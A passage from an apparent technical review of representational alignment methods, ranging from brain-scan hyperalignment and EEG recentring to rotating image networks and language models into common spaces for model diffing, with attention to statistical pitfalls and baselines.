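The SRM can also help find differences, which is closer to the purpose of model diffing. Chen and colleagues used scans of 40 people who had listened to a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Half had received background information favouring one interpretation, and half the other. The researchers used a classifier to predict from the scans which group each person belonged to.

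The researchers first fitted an SRM to everyone and subtracted the shared response. They then fitted a second SRM to what remained within each group, which removed responses specific to individuals.

| Data used by the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.72 |
| Response shared by everyone | 0.54 |
| Scans minus the response shared by everyone | 0.70 |
| Response shared within each group, with nothing subtracted first | 0.72 |
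| Response shared within each group, after the subtraction | 0.82 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Neither step helped by itself, but together they raised accuracy by ten percentage points. The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06, and the researchers tried several numbers of dimensions for both steps, so the true gain may be smaller.

The same procedure failed with two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Their "shared" response could be used to identify a person's group about 70 percent of the time, so subtracting it removed the difference the researchers were looking for. A component that a method labels as shared can still contain the change of interest.

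There is also evidence that the differences left after alignment are real. The review *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that compared people's brain responses in two independent sets of data. Hyperalignment made the differences between people smaller, but in 82 percent of the brain patches tested, those differences were more consistent across the two sets than with anatomical matching.

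### Why the common axes are not features

It is tempting to read each row of S as something that all the brains represent, such as the presence of a face. The fit does not support this. For any k × k rotation or reflection Q,

(WᵢQᵀ)(QS) = WᵢS

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The new bases WᵢQᵀ also satisfy the orthonormal constraint. Replacing S by QS and every Wᵢ by WᵢQᵀ therefore leaves every prediction and every error unchanged.

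If one row of S follows faces and another follows houses, rotating them by 45 degrees gives rows for "faces plus houses" and "houses minus faces" that fit the recordings just as well, much as with "cat" and "car" above. Hyperalignment and the SRM can therefore match subspaces but not individual features.

Researchers can still choose axes by some further rule, such as ordering them by how much of the response they explain. When Haxby and colleagues did this, the leading axes did not correspond well to the brain's known face and house areas. They found a face direction only by using labels to look for the direction in the common space that best separated responses to faces from responses to objects. When converted back into each person's voxels, this direction closely matched the face area that a standard test had located in that person. *Hyperalignment* reports that it accounted for 7 percent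 of the variation in responses to the film, compared with 22 percent for the leading axis, so a direction can be meaningful even if it explains little of the response.

Andreella and colleagues remove the ambiguity by favoring solutions that combine nearby voxels. Before the singular value decomposition, they add a matrix whose entries are larger for voxels that lie closer together. This yields a single solution that researchers can display as a brain map. However, the preference comes from anatomy and does not show that the brain uses the chosen axes.

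### When people have not seen the same things

All these methods need a common set of inputs. Connectivity hyperalignment avoids this requirement by describing each point in the brain by its connections instead of its responses. Here "connection" means only that the activity of two places rises and falls together. For example, *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* divides the cortex into 360 regions and computes the correlation between the activity at each of 59,412 points and the average activity of each region.

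Each region then takes the place of a moment of the film. A given region's correlations with the points in one part of a person's cortex form a pattern, and the Procrustes rotations align different people's patterns for the same region. The people can watch different films or lie at rest. The method still assumes that region 17 in one brain corresponds to region 17 in another. Anatomy provides this coarse pairing for brains, but nothing equivalent exists for the units of two separately trained networks.

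*Hyperalignment* compares the two approaches on the same film data, averaged over small patches across the whole cortex:

| Agreement between people | Matched by anatomy | Aligned by responses | Aligned by connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of connection patterns | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of similarity matrices | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Film segments identified | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

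Each method did best on the kind of data it had aligned but also greatly improved results on the other kind, so it is unlikely that either alignment merely fitted noise.

Rotating a single fixed region cannot change its similarity matrix, so agreement between matrices stays exactly the same. The improvement in the second row comes from a refinement for whole brains, in which researchers fit rotations in many small overlapping patches and combine them. This moves some activity from one patch into its neighbours, so each patch contains somewhat different information than before.

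#### Using an artificial network as the go-between

Newer methods fill in the missing pairs with artificial neural networks. In *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data*, Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues (2024) trained a network for each person to predict that person's brain response to any picture. If only one person had seen a picture, the other person's network supplied the missing response, and they fitted a linear map between the two brains from such pairs. On 300 test pictures that both people had seen, maps fitted on 1,600 unshared pictures reached an average correlation of 0.435, slightly above the 0.429 from maps fitted on 700 shared pictures. Each shared picture helped more than an unshared one, but many more unshared pictures were available.

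Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, placed the recordings in a common space using ResNet-50, a network trained to classify images. They trained a separate encoder for each person to compress brain responses into 32 numbers. They also trained a decoder, shared by everyone, to use these numbers to reconstruct ResNet-50's activations for the picture the person was viewing. The encoders therefore had to produce similar numbers for two people looking at similar pictures.

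They tested the method on 128 pictures that four people had all seen and that had not been used to fit any of the alignments. For each picture, they took one person's code and found the nearest code from another person. With the new method, the nearest code belonged to the same picture 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for the SRM, 18.4 percent for Procrustes alignment and 0.8 percent for guessing. The older methods had less data, since they could use only the 872 other pictures that everyone had seen, while the new method used the thousands that each person had seen alone.

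The researchers also shuffled the pairing between brain responses and ResNet-50 activations during training. The codes then clustered by person instead of by picture content, so the original result depended on the true pairing. But the common space can represent only what ResNet-50 also represents, so citing the aligned brains' resemblance to ResNet-50 as a discovery would be circular.

The same study shows how noise can make a shared space look better than it is. When the researchers reconstructed a brain recording from its own code, the correlation was 0.75 for Procrustes, 0.71 for the SRM and 0.61 for the new method. When they compared the reconstruction with a separate recording of the same person viewing the same picture, all three scored between 0.17 and 0.19, with no significant difference, so the older methods' advantage had come from reproducing noise.

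### Recentring brain waves

An alignment can succeed by one measure and have no effect on another. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, found an example in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. People can use EEG to control a device by imagining movements, but a decoder trained on some people often works poorly on others. The usual remedy is to recentre each person's data on a common point.

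In the main dataset, 19 people imagined moving the right hand, the left hand, both hands, the feet or the tongue. The researchers summarised each trial as an 8 × 8 covariance matrix, which records how strong the signal is at each of eight electrodes and how the signals vary together. If C is the matrix for one trial and C̄ is the person's average, recentring replaces C by

C̄^(−½) C C̄^(−½)

so that everyone's average becomes the identity matrix. As a control, the researchers applied one common transformation to everybody, which leaves the differences between people's averages in place.

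They then tested whether a classifier could identify a person from a single trial. It was right 95.9 percent of the time with the control, but 5.4 percent of the time after each person's data were recentred separately, about the 5.3 percent expected from guessing. Identification also fell to chance level in two public datasets.

To see whether people's representations had become more alike, the researchers computed the ten distances between each person's average responses to the five imagined movements. The average rank correlation between two people's sets of distances was 0.181 both with the control and after individual recentring. No distance had changed by more than 1.81 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is the size of a computer's rounding errors.

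#### Why the distances could not change

The researchers used a standard distance between covariance matrices, which depends only on the eigenvalues of P⁻¹Q, where P and Q are the two matrices. Recentring turns them into EPEᵀ and EQEᵀ, with the same matrix E for all of one person's trials. The product then becomes

(EPEᵀ)⁻¹(EQEᵀ) = (Eᵀ)⁻¹(P⁻¹Q)Eᵀ

which has the same eigenvalues as P⁻¹Q, so the distance is unchanged. This property was already known. Notaro and colleagues proved that it carries over to the distances between a person's average responses, because the averages transform in the same way as the single trials.

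With one electrode, a covariance matrix is a single number, the power of the signal, and the distance between two readings depends only on their ratio. Recentring divides each person's readings by their geometric mean. In an invented example with two people:

| | Hand | Feet | Feet ÷ hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, before | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Person B, before | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Person A, after | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
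| Person B, after | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2 |

Before recentring, any reading of 100 must come from B. Afterwards, both people's readings are around 1, and because readings vary between trials, it is hard to tell from one reading who produced it. Recentring leaves the ratios unchanged at 4 and 2.

Recentring leaves this correlation unchanged whatever the data, so the constant value of 0.181 is not evidence that recentring failed to make people's representations more alike. Rotating a system's representations also leaves its similarity matrix unchanged, so comparing these matrices cannot show the effect of an alignment that only rotates.

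The researchers also tried a second distance that their proof does not cover, so recentring could have changed the agreement between people. Agreement went only from 0.234 to 0.236. This is better evidence that recentring preserves the relations between movements, though it comes from one dataset because the two public ones had too few people and movements for a reliable estimate.

#### What better decoding proves

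Recentring improved decoding. The researchers trained two simple decoders on all but one person and tested them on that person. In one public dataset of four imagined movements, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, recentring raised accuracy from 0.318 to 0.453 for one decoder and from 0.356 to 0.456 for the other. The gains were somewhat smaller in the other public dataset. In the main dataset they were only 0.020 and 0.030, and the 0.020 gain was not statistically significant.

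The one-electrode example shows how this can happen while all the distances stay the same. Before recentring, no single threshold separates hand from feet for both people, because B's lower reading is far above A's higher one. Afterwards, a threshold of 1 works for both. Better decoding across people shows that they now share a usable boundary, but not that the relations between their movements have become more alike.

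Decoding across people gives some evidence that a difference points the same way in both of them, which a table of distances cannot provide. If B's two readings were swapped, the distance between them would be the same, but the common threshold would misclassify both readings every time.

The film-segment test supports a stronger conclusion than the EEG decoders do because it requires much more detailed agreement between people's responses. Hyperalignment used one half of the film to predict which of more than 1,000 moments in the other half corresponded across people, while the EEG decoders only had to choose among four movements.

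#### When agreement rises too far

A more flexible alignment can change the distances, but then higher agreement may be spurious. Notaro and colleagues showed this with twelve artificial "people" whose true agreement they had set at 0.30. They trained a small network on the combined data and measured agreement in its activations. The measured value was 0.461 without alignment, already too high, and still 0.461 after they subtracted each person's average. A more flexible method, which also matched the spread of each person's data to a common reference, raised it to 0.837.

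When the researchers gave all twelve the same underlying structure, so that the true agreement was 1, the flexible method raised the measured agreement from 0.694 to 0.945. That increase reflected structure they really shared. With real brains, nobody knows the true agreement, and the two increases would look much the same.

Neuroscientists often judge such figures against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement that noisy data allow. Here the ceiling was the correlation between each person's distances and the average of everyone else's. The flexible method raised this ceiling as well, from 0.626 to 0.898, so the comparison did not expose the false result. The gap between agreement and ceiling shrank from 0.165 to 0.061, which would normally suggest better alignment.

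## Image networks trained from different starting points: the shared response model

Three of the researchers who had developed the SRM for brain scans later tried it on artificial networks, with each network replacing a person. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that learn the same task from different starting points end up with rotated versions of one representation. Earlier theory had predicted this for linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights, if training starts from small weights and moves in small steps. It was unclear whether the prediction held for ordinary, nonlinear networks.

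### Ten networks in place of ten people

Lu and colleagues used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have 10 and 100 categories. They trained ten simple convolutional networks (ConvNets) and ten copies of ResNet18, a deeper, 18-layer design, on each collection, making 40 networks in all. The ConvNets were very small by current standards, with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and one fully connected layer before the output.

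After training, the researchers recorded the networks' activations at every other layer of ResNet18, using images that were not in any network's training data. They fitted an SRM for each of these layers on some of the images and did all further analysis on the rest. According to the poster by Lu and colleagues, the shared space had as many dimensions as the layer had units, so the SRM could only rotate or reflect each network's activations, without discarding any dimensions.

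### Equal similarity matrices imply a rotation

Let A and B hold two networks' activations, with one column per image. Each column is normalised, so that the entries of AᵀA are the correlations between the network's activations for every pair of images. Lu and colleagues proved that AᵀA = BᵀB exactly when

A = W_A S and B = W_B S

for some common S, where W_A and W_B have orthonormal columns. Two networks thus have the same similarity matrix if and only if each is a rotation (or reflection) of one common representation.

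One direction holds because if A = W_A S, then AᵀA = SᵀW_AᵀW_A S = SᵀS, and the same calculation gives BᵀB = SᵀS.

For the other direction, suppose that AᵀA = BᵀB.

1. Factor this common matrix as VΣ²Vᵀ, where V has orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal with positive entries.
2. Define S = ΣVᵀ, W_A = AVΣ⁻¹ and W_B = BVΣ⁻¹.
3. W_A has orthonormal columns, because W_AᵀW_A = Σ⁻¹Vᵀ(AᵀA)VΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹Σ²Σ⁻¹ = I.
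4. W_A S = AVVᵀ = A, because VVᵀ removes only directions that A sends to zero anyway. Steps 3 and 4 work in the same way for B.

The published proof factors A and B separately, which requires assuming that no two singular values are equal. Starting from the common matrix avoids that assumption.

The proposition concerns normalised activations. Normalising matters because correlation subtracts each activation's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average. With two units, the activations (1, 2) and (2, 3) have a correlation of +1, because both rise from the first unit to the second. Rotating both clockwise by 15 degrees gives about (1.5, 1.7) and (2.7, 2.4), whose correlation is −1. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters in image networks and found a fairly small effect.

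### Comparing images across networks

Real networks never have exactly equal similarity matrices, so the researchers needed to measure how well the SRM had aligned them. They compared the within-network matrix AᵀA with a between-network matrix AᵀB, which correlates the first network's activation for each image with the second network's activation for every image. If the networks share both a representation and its coordinates, the two matrices are equal. If B = QA for some rotation Q, the between-network matrix is AᵀQA, which is generally quite different from AᵀA.

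The effect appears in networks A and B from the opening example, which store features F and G in rotated coordinates. The table uses cosines because the correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be +1 or −1.

| Comparison | F with F | F with G | G with F | G with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Within B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A with B, before alignment | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
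| A with B, after alignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final score is the correlation between the entries of the average between-network matrix and those of the average within-network matrix. With ten networks, the researchers compared each one with the average of the other nine.

The researchers first tested the shared response model (SRM) on a case where they knew the answer, because its fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best. They trained one network on a toy classification task and multiplied its activations by ten random rotations to make ten artificial networks. They fitted the SRM on some inputs and tested it on others. Over 50 runs, the between-network matrix closely resembled the within-network matrix after alignment but not before. The SRM can therefore find rotations that exist. But the ten copies contained no noise and differed only by rotation, so the simulation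 does not show how the SRM scores networks that agree only partly or not at all.

### High agreement in the last layer

In the last layer before the output, the SRM explained 91 percent of the variance in the ConvNets trained on CIFAR10 and 89 percent in those trained on CIFAR100. It explained less in the earlier ConvNet layers and in ResNet18. The networks' similarity matrices, which need no alignment, also agreed less in those cases, so at least part of the weaker fit probably came from real differences between the networks rather than a failure to find the right rotations. Lu and colleagues suggested that early layers and larger networks are less constrained, so their representations can differ more.

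The between-network matrix also grew more similar to the within-network matrix during training, which the researchers interpreted as gradual convergence. However, they compared the between-network matrix at every stage with the final within-network matrix. Each network approaches its own final state as it trains, so the similarity could increase even if the networks were not becoming more alike.

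Mehrer and colleagues compared networks at the same stage of training and found the opposite trend. They trained ten nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, then measured the shared variance (squared correlation) between their tables of distances for 1,000 test images. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and then fell. It was also lower in deeper layers, whereas the SRM's fit to the ConvNets had improved with depth.

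The disagreement turned out to be mostly about images within a category. In the last layer, the networks arranged the ten category averages in much the same way, but not the individual images:

| Shared variance, last layer | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between individual images | 44% | 74% |
| Between category averages | 88% | 95% |

Averages of randomly chosen images agreed less than category averages did, so averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. The Euclidean column is the fairer comparison with the SRM, because rotations preserve Euclidean distances. The size of the disagreement also depends on the network's design; in a seven-layer network, agreement by correlation distance fell only to 71 percent.

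These results are compatible with the 91 percent figure. In the last layer of a good classifier, much of the variance is between categories, so a rotation that lines up the categories will explain that variance even if it misplaces the images within each category.

### When ten labels are enough

The last layer may be the least informative place to look for a shared representation. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, late in training, a classifier's last-layer activations gather tightly around their category averages, which become equally long and equally far apart. Any two sets of ten equally spaced points differ only by their size and a rotation or reflection. Two networks that had fully collapsed in this way would therefore match almost perfectly just because both had learned the same ten labels. Lu and colleagues trained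 their networks until convergence but did not measure how far they had collapsed.

They also reported no shuffled-pairing test. Their only baseline, the unaligned activations, shows that the networks use different coordinates but not how high the SRM would score without a real match. The shared response is an average over all ten networks, so even ten unrelated sets of activations would score about 10 percent. The researchers did not specify whether they first subtracted each unit's average. If they did not, the score without a real match could be much higher. These networks set negative values to zero, so their activations can have a large average that a rotation could match regardless of how the images were paired.

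Scrambling individual images would probably still have lowered the score a lot, because the researchers tested the rotations on images they had not used for fitting. Scrambling whole categories would be a more revealing test, for example by pairing one network's cats with another's trucks during both fitting and testing. In fully collapsed networks, the fit would remain perfect, because a rotation or reflection can put equally spaced points in any order. A high score would then be no evidence that both networks place cats nearer to dogs than to trucks.

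Untrained networks would make another useful baseline, since some agreement between networks comes from the images and the network design rather than from training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a study of 162 trained models, found that untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance. Those dimensions differed strongly from the ones that trained models share, so training also produces common structure.

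### What the remaining variance can contain

Even without collapse, explaining 91 percent of the variance does not mean accounting for 91 percent of what a network uses, because variance depends on how strongly a feature shows in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two independent properties of its input, one simple and linear, the other complicated and nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the simple property explained over 50 percent of the variance and the complicated one only about 5 percent.

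A rotation could therefore explain 91 percent of the variance and still fail to match a feature that half of a network's task depends on. An auditor who treated the other 9 percent as noise might discard the change that mattered.

The SRM would not identify individual features even if it explained everything, because its common axes can be rotated freely. Yet the original units of image networks are not arbitrary directions. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the units of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. They then rotated one network's activations by increasing amounts and paired the units again each time. If the units were arbitrary, rotation would not change the correlation. For copies of ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10 from different starting points, the correlation fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers.

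A likely cause is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which favours some axes over others. The SRM and similarity matrices do not capture which axes are favoured. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, although their original axes matched less well than the best rotation did.

### Later tests of the rotation

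*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, supports the main finding. It used one of the same network designs, ResNet-18, and the same two image collections. Li and Ni trained three networks on each collection and correlated every last-layer unit with the same-numbered unit in another network. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on half of the test images and measured the correlation on the other half.

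| Average correlation between matching units | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.003 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.902 |

Comparing units by index number is useless without alignment. The mismatch that remains after alignment is larger than it may seem from these figures, since a correlation of 0.813 corresponds to about 66 percent of shared variance. Differences between categories probably account for much of the agreement here too, because Li and Ni also used the last layer.

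In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) tested whether anything specific to a network survives both collapse and rotation. They trained five small networks on handwritten digits until their activations had collapsed. Rotating one network's activations onto another's still left a reconstruction error of about 13 percent. They then transferred each network's final classifying layer into the coordinates of each other network. From the transferred layer's average outputs for each digit, they correctly identified its original network for all 20 ordered pairs. The p-value was 0.0083, the smallest this test could give, because the identities of five networks can be shuffled in only 120 ways. The remaining differences are consistent enough to identify a network, but the experiment did not test whether they affect its behaviour.

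### Why training might lead to a rotation

Lu and colleagues thought the agreement followed directly from the networks' common images and common task, because a classifier can work equally well with any rotation of its last hidden layer. But the same is true of far more than rotations. If the output is Wh, where h is the activation and W holds the output weights, then for any invertible matrix M

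(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

M can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the similarity matrix. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, no amount of training data for the task can rule out such changes. Something else must explain why a rotation, which cannot stretch anything, fits so well.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that linear networks with one hidden layer can in general have almost any hidden representation without changing their output on the training data. As a demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The data fix the similarity matrix only under a further condition, such as keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. All solutions that meet the same condition then have hidden activations on the training inputs that are rotations or reflections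 of one another. Networks that best withstand random noise in their weights also have a fixed similarity matrix, but withstanding noise in the inputs is not enough to fix it.

The researchers also rearranged a trained nonlinear network so that its activations for 1,024 handwritten digits formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same category as before. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a network, and the theory suggests that a preference for small weights may be one reason why separate runs agree. But this example shows that two networks can give the same answers even when no rotation will match their hidden representations. An auditor who finds such a mismatch between two models can't conclude from that alone that they behave differently.

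## Language models of different sizes and designs: one space for many models

The image networks that Lu and colleagues compared had the same design and width, so a square rotation matrix could map any one of them onto any other. Language models from different developers usually differ in both. Fitting a separate map for every ordered pair of models also takes many maps, 20 for five models and 90 for ten. These maps can be inconsistent, since going from model A to B and then to C may not give the same result as going directly from A to C. Generalized Procrustes analysis, the procedure behind hyperalignment, needs only one map per model and avoids this inconsistency, because it rotates each model into a common space.

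In October 2026, Gabriel and colleagues applied this method to five small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on any earlier one. Mamba-1.4B is a state-space model, which compresses all the preceding text into a fixed-size state.

### Rotating models of unequal width

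Qwen2.5's activations contain 1,536 numbers and those of the other four models contain 2,048, so no rotation can map one onto the other directly. Gabriel and colleagues averaged each text's activations over its tokens, which gave one vector h per text and model. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 100 directions along which each model's vectors varied most, and discarded the rest. A text's position in the common space is

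z = R Vᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the model's average activation, the columns of V are its 100 directions, and R is its 100 × 100 rotation. The rotations bring all five models as close as possible to their shared average, so no model serves as the reference.

PCA processes one model at a time, so it can't create a false match between two models. But it can hide a real change, because it removes, before the comparison, features that vary little, even if the model depends on them.

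Two other methods keep every direction. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) adds zeros to the shorter activation vectors until all have as many entries as the longest, then rotates them. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) fits a rectangular matrix W with orthonormal columns, which places a small model's activations in a larger space without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The two methods are equivalent because, if Q is a square rotation matrix and W consists of its first columns, Q applied to the padded activation (h, 0) equals Wh.

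### Finding the same text in another model

Gabriel and colleagues wrote two sets of 200 short texts in ten categories and used the second set to replicate results from the first. In each set, they used the 160 texts that were neither program code nor in a foreign language, fitting the common space on 128 of them and holding out the other 32, until each text had been held out once. They scored the space with the nearest-neighbour test described earlier. A held-out text passed if, of the positions given by a second model, the one closest by cosine to its position in the first model belonged to the same text. They averaged the results over all 20 ordered pairs of models.

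For comparison, they fitted a least-squares linear map between the full activations of each ordered pair.

| Retrieval accuracy (chance 0.03) | Common space | Pairwise linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, second set | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 to 75 percent of the way through the layers, first set | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

The final-layer result is good evidence that the method matched individual texts. The 32 held-out texts came from eight categories, about four per category, so a method that identified only the category would have scored about 0.25.

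This evidence is weaker for fine distinctions, because the texts were so varied. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. Across all pairs of sentences, the average correlation between models was about 0.53. When they counted only each sentence's closest neighbours, about 0.5 percent of the sentences, it was about 0.10. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations tend to shrink when the values cover a narrower range. Still, a common space that separates a question from nonsense may not separate two similar questions.

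Comparing the common space with the linear maps doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. A rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 adjustable numbers, while each linear map has millions, estimated from the same 128 texts. The common space also uses all five models at once. Testing a linear map restricted to the same 100 directions would have shown how much of the advantage came from rotation.

In the middle layers, the ranking reversed. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a rotation works well only where the models have converged, which in their study was the final layer. The shape of the data may also have contributed, because just two directions contained at least 98 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers. Unlike a linear map, a rotation cannot rescale these directions, so small mismatches along them can outweigh everything else.

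#### The state-space model

Mamba matched the transformers less closely than they matched one another. In the first set of texts, a text's nearest neighbour was the same in two transformers 39 percent of the time on average, compared with 23 percent for pairs that included Mamba and 0.6 percent by chance. Yet the most accurate of the 20 linear maps, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's activations may be rotated or scaled differently from the transformers' rather than incompatible with them. Rotation alone can't explain the difference, because it leaves every text's nearest neighbours the same. If the models differ only in their coordinates, Mamba must stretch some directions relative to the transformers, and undoing that requires a linear map that does more than rotate.

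### Signals that did not hold up

Several of the study's early results that looked like evidence of a match had simpler explanations. Agreement between the models about which categories of text resemble each other was 0.91 across all ten categories. Much of this came from code and foreign-language text, which every model placed far from everything else. Without those two categories, agreement fell to 0.81, and shuffled category labels could score nearly as high.

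Retrieval through the common space was most accurate at the embedding layer (0.99), but only because all the models had received the same words.

Accuracy also stopped improving once the common space had 200 dimensions, because there were only 128 texts. After their average is subtracted, 128 texts can vary in at most 127 directions, so all further dimensions were empty. The researchers first took the plateau as a sign of how much structure the models share, but the number of shared dimensions remains unknown.

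In the most instructive error, a question's position in the common space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. The researchers gave Pythia 48 questions and checked whether questions close together in the space had the same outcome, right or wrong. Nearest neighbours agreed 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after shuffling the outcomes.

However, Pythia had answered 21 of the 24 factual questions correctly and none of the 24 arithmetic ones. The space already separated arithmetic from facts, which was enough to produce the result. Among the factual questions alone, neighbours agreed 83 percent of the time, against 77 percent after shuffling, a difference that chance could easily produce. A harder set of 40 factual questions gave nearly the same figures. These two tests included only three and five wrong answers, so they could have missed a weak signal.

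The original shuffled test missed the problem because shuffling across all the questions also broke the link between outcome and category. Shuffling only within each category would have preserved that link and shown that it explained the result. An auditor who wants to connect a feature to a behaviour also needs to shuffle within categories.

The researchers hoped to use the space to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. This had no benefit in four kinds of task, because none of the three weaker models ever beat the best one.

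### Text unlike the fitting texts

The common space also worked poorly for some kinds of text that weren't used to fit it. Gabriel and colleagues tested this with groups of ten texts, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. Commands and plain lists, also not used in the fitting, reached 0.90, but mathematical expressions reached only 0.30. Numbers were not the main difficulty, since ordinary prose full of numbers scored 0.81, while notation with many symbols and fewer numbers scored 0.24. These figures are rough because there were only ten texts of each type.

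This failure doesn't prove that the models represent mathematics differently. The fitting data may have left some directions almost unused, as still pictures did when brain alignments fitted on them failed on a film. The results for code and foreign-language text support this explanation. When the researchers added examples of both to the fitting data, accuracy on held-out examples of these two categories rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while accuracy on the original eight fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. They did not repeat the test with mathematical notation.

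### One dictionary for ten sizes of Pythia

Sawmya and colleagues used rotation as a step towards comparing features in the Pythia family, which includes models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of each of 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions. They then fitted a Procrustes map from each of the nine smaller models, the narrowest with a width of 128, into the 5,120-dimensional space of the largest.

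They had trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 dictionary entries on the largest model, allowing only one entry to be active per question. A second language model labelled the entries with names like "Newton's Laws Applications", and the researchers kept those whose labels passed an automatic check. They then applied the dictionary to each smaller model's rotated activations and measured the share of these entries that became active.

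Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5 percent of the concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95 percent, and larger models generally activated more than 98 percent. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store such concepts.

The jump could instead come from the alignment. If a small model's activations are arranged differently from the large model's, no rotation will align all its concepts with the dictionary. The dictionary would then miss concepts that the small model does represent, creating a spurious difference between the models. Training a dictionary on the 160-million-parameter model itself would help distinguish these explanations.

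Sawmya and colleagues computed CKA and the correlation between the models' tables of cosines to confirm that the rotations had worked, but these checks are inconclusive. CKA was above 0.90 even for the smallest model. The correlation between cosines was only 0.34 for that model, rose sharply from the 410-million-parameter model onward, and exceeded 0.95 for models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

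Rotation doesn't change either score, so a random rotation would have produced exactly the same values. The scores measure how alike the models were before rotation. The correlation rises sharply at the same size as the number of active concepts does, which makes the alignment explanation more plausible. The researchers don't report held-out retrieval or a shuffled-pairing test, either of which would have tested the rotations.

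They also applied the dictionary to earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, but do not describe any rotation for that comparison. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. As in McCann's comparison of two Pythia-70m checkpoints, some of these changes may reflect shifting coordinates rather than concepts the model lost and regained.

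### Agreement on single inputs

A similarity score such as CKA gives one number for a whole collection of inputs. Once many models share a space, researchers can also measure how closely the models agree on each input. Saha and colleagues fitted the average of all the rotated models, which they call a barycenter, and projected new inputs into the same space. An input's score is the cosine between its positions in two models, averaged over every pair of models.

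Across language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, the nearest match among 300 sentences was the right one between 55 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the model. Agreement between the models was highest for short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as somebody sitting in a chair, and lowest for technical statements, fragments and text that resembled search-engine spam.

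Sentences that were more predictable from general patterns in language produced more agreement, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency and several aspects of meaning. But the partial correlation was only 0.19, so predictability explains less than 4 percent of the remaining variation. Scores from untrained language models correlated weakly with those from trained ones, so a little of the pattern comes from the text or the network design rather than from training.

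Evidence suggests that such scores reflect more than the particular models in the average. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, aligned four image networks and measured how far each network's representation of each of 1,024 Wikipedia images was from the networks' average. When they left one network out, the disagreement among the other three predicted how far the omitted network was from their average, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.43. The networks' representations of images they agreed on also matched language models' representations of the captions better, in some cases twice as well.

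A score of this kind could help with model diffing by ranking inputs by how much their representations differ between two versions of a model, without first identifying any features. The ranking would need a baseline, because representations of unusual technical text differ even between models that nobody has deliberately changed. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point could provide one.

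### Strict and flexible maps

A general linear map, unlike a rotation, can stretch, shrink or delete directions, so it can remove differences that an auditor wants to find. Suppose a new version of a model represents a feature half as strongly as the old version. The weakening is still visible after the best rotation, but a general linear map can double the feature's strength and make the two versions look identical.

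In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison of the two kinds of map. They used nine small language models, each trained on a different language, and about 5,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages. They fitted three kinds of map on 80 percent of the sentences and tested them on the rest. To limit overfitting, they penalised large weights in the linear map and tuned the penalty on separate data.

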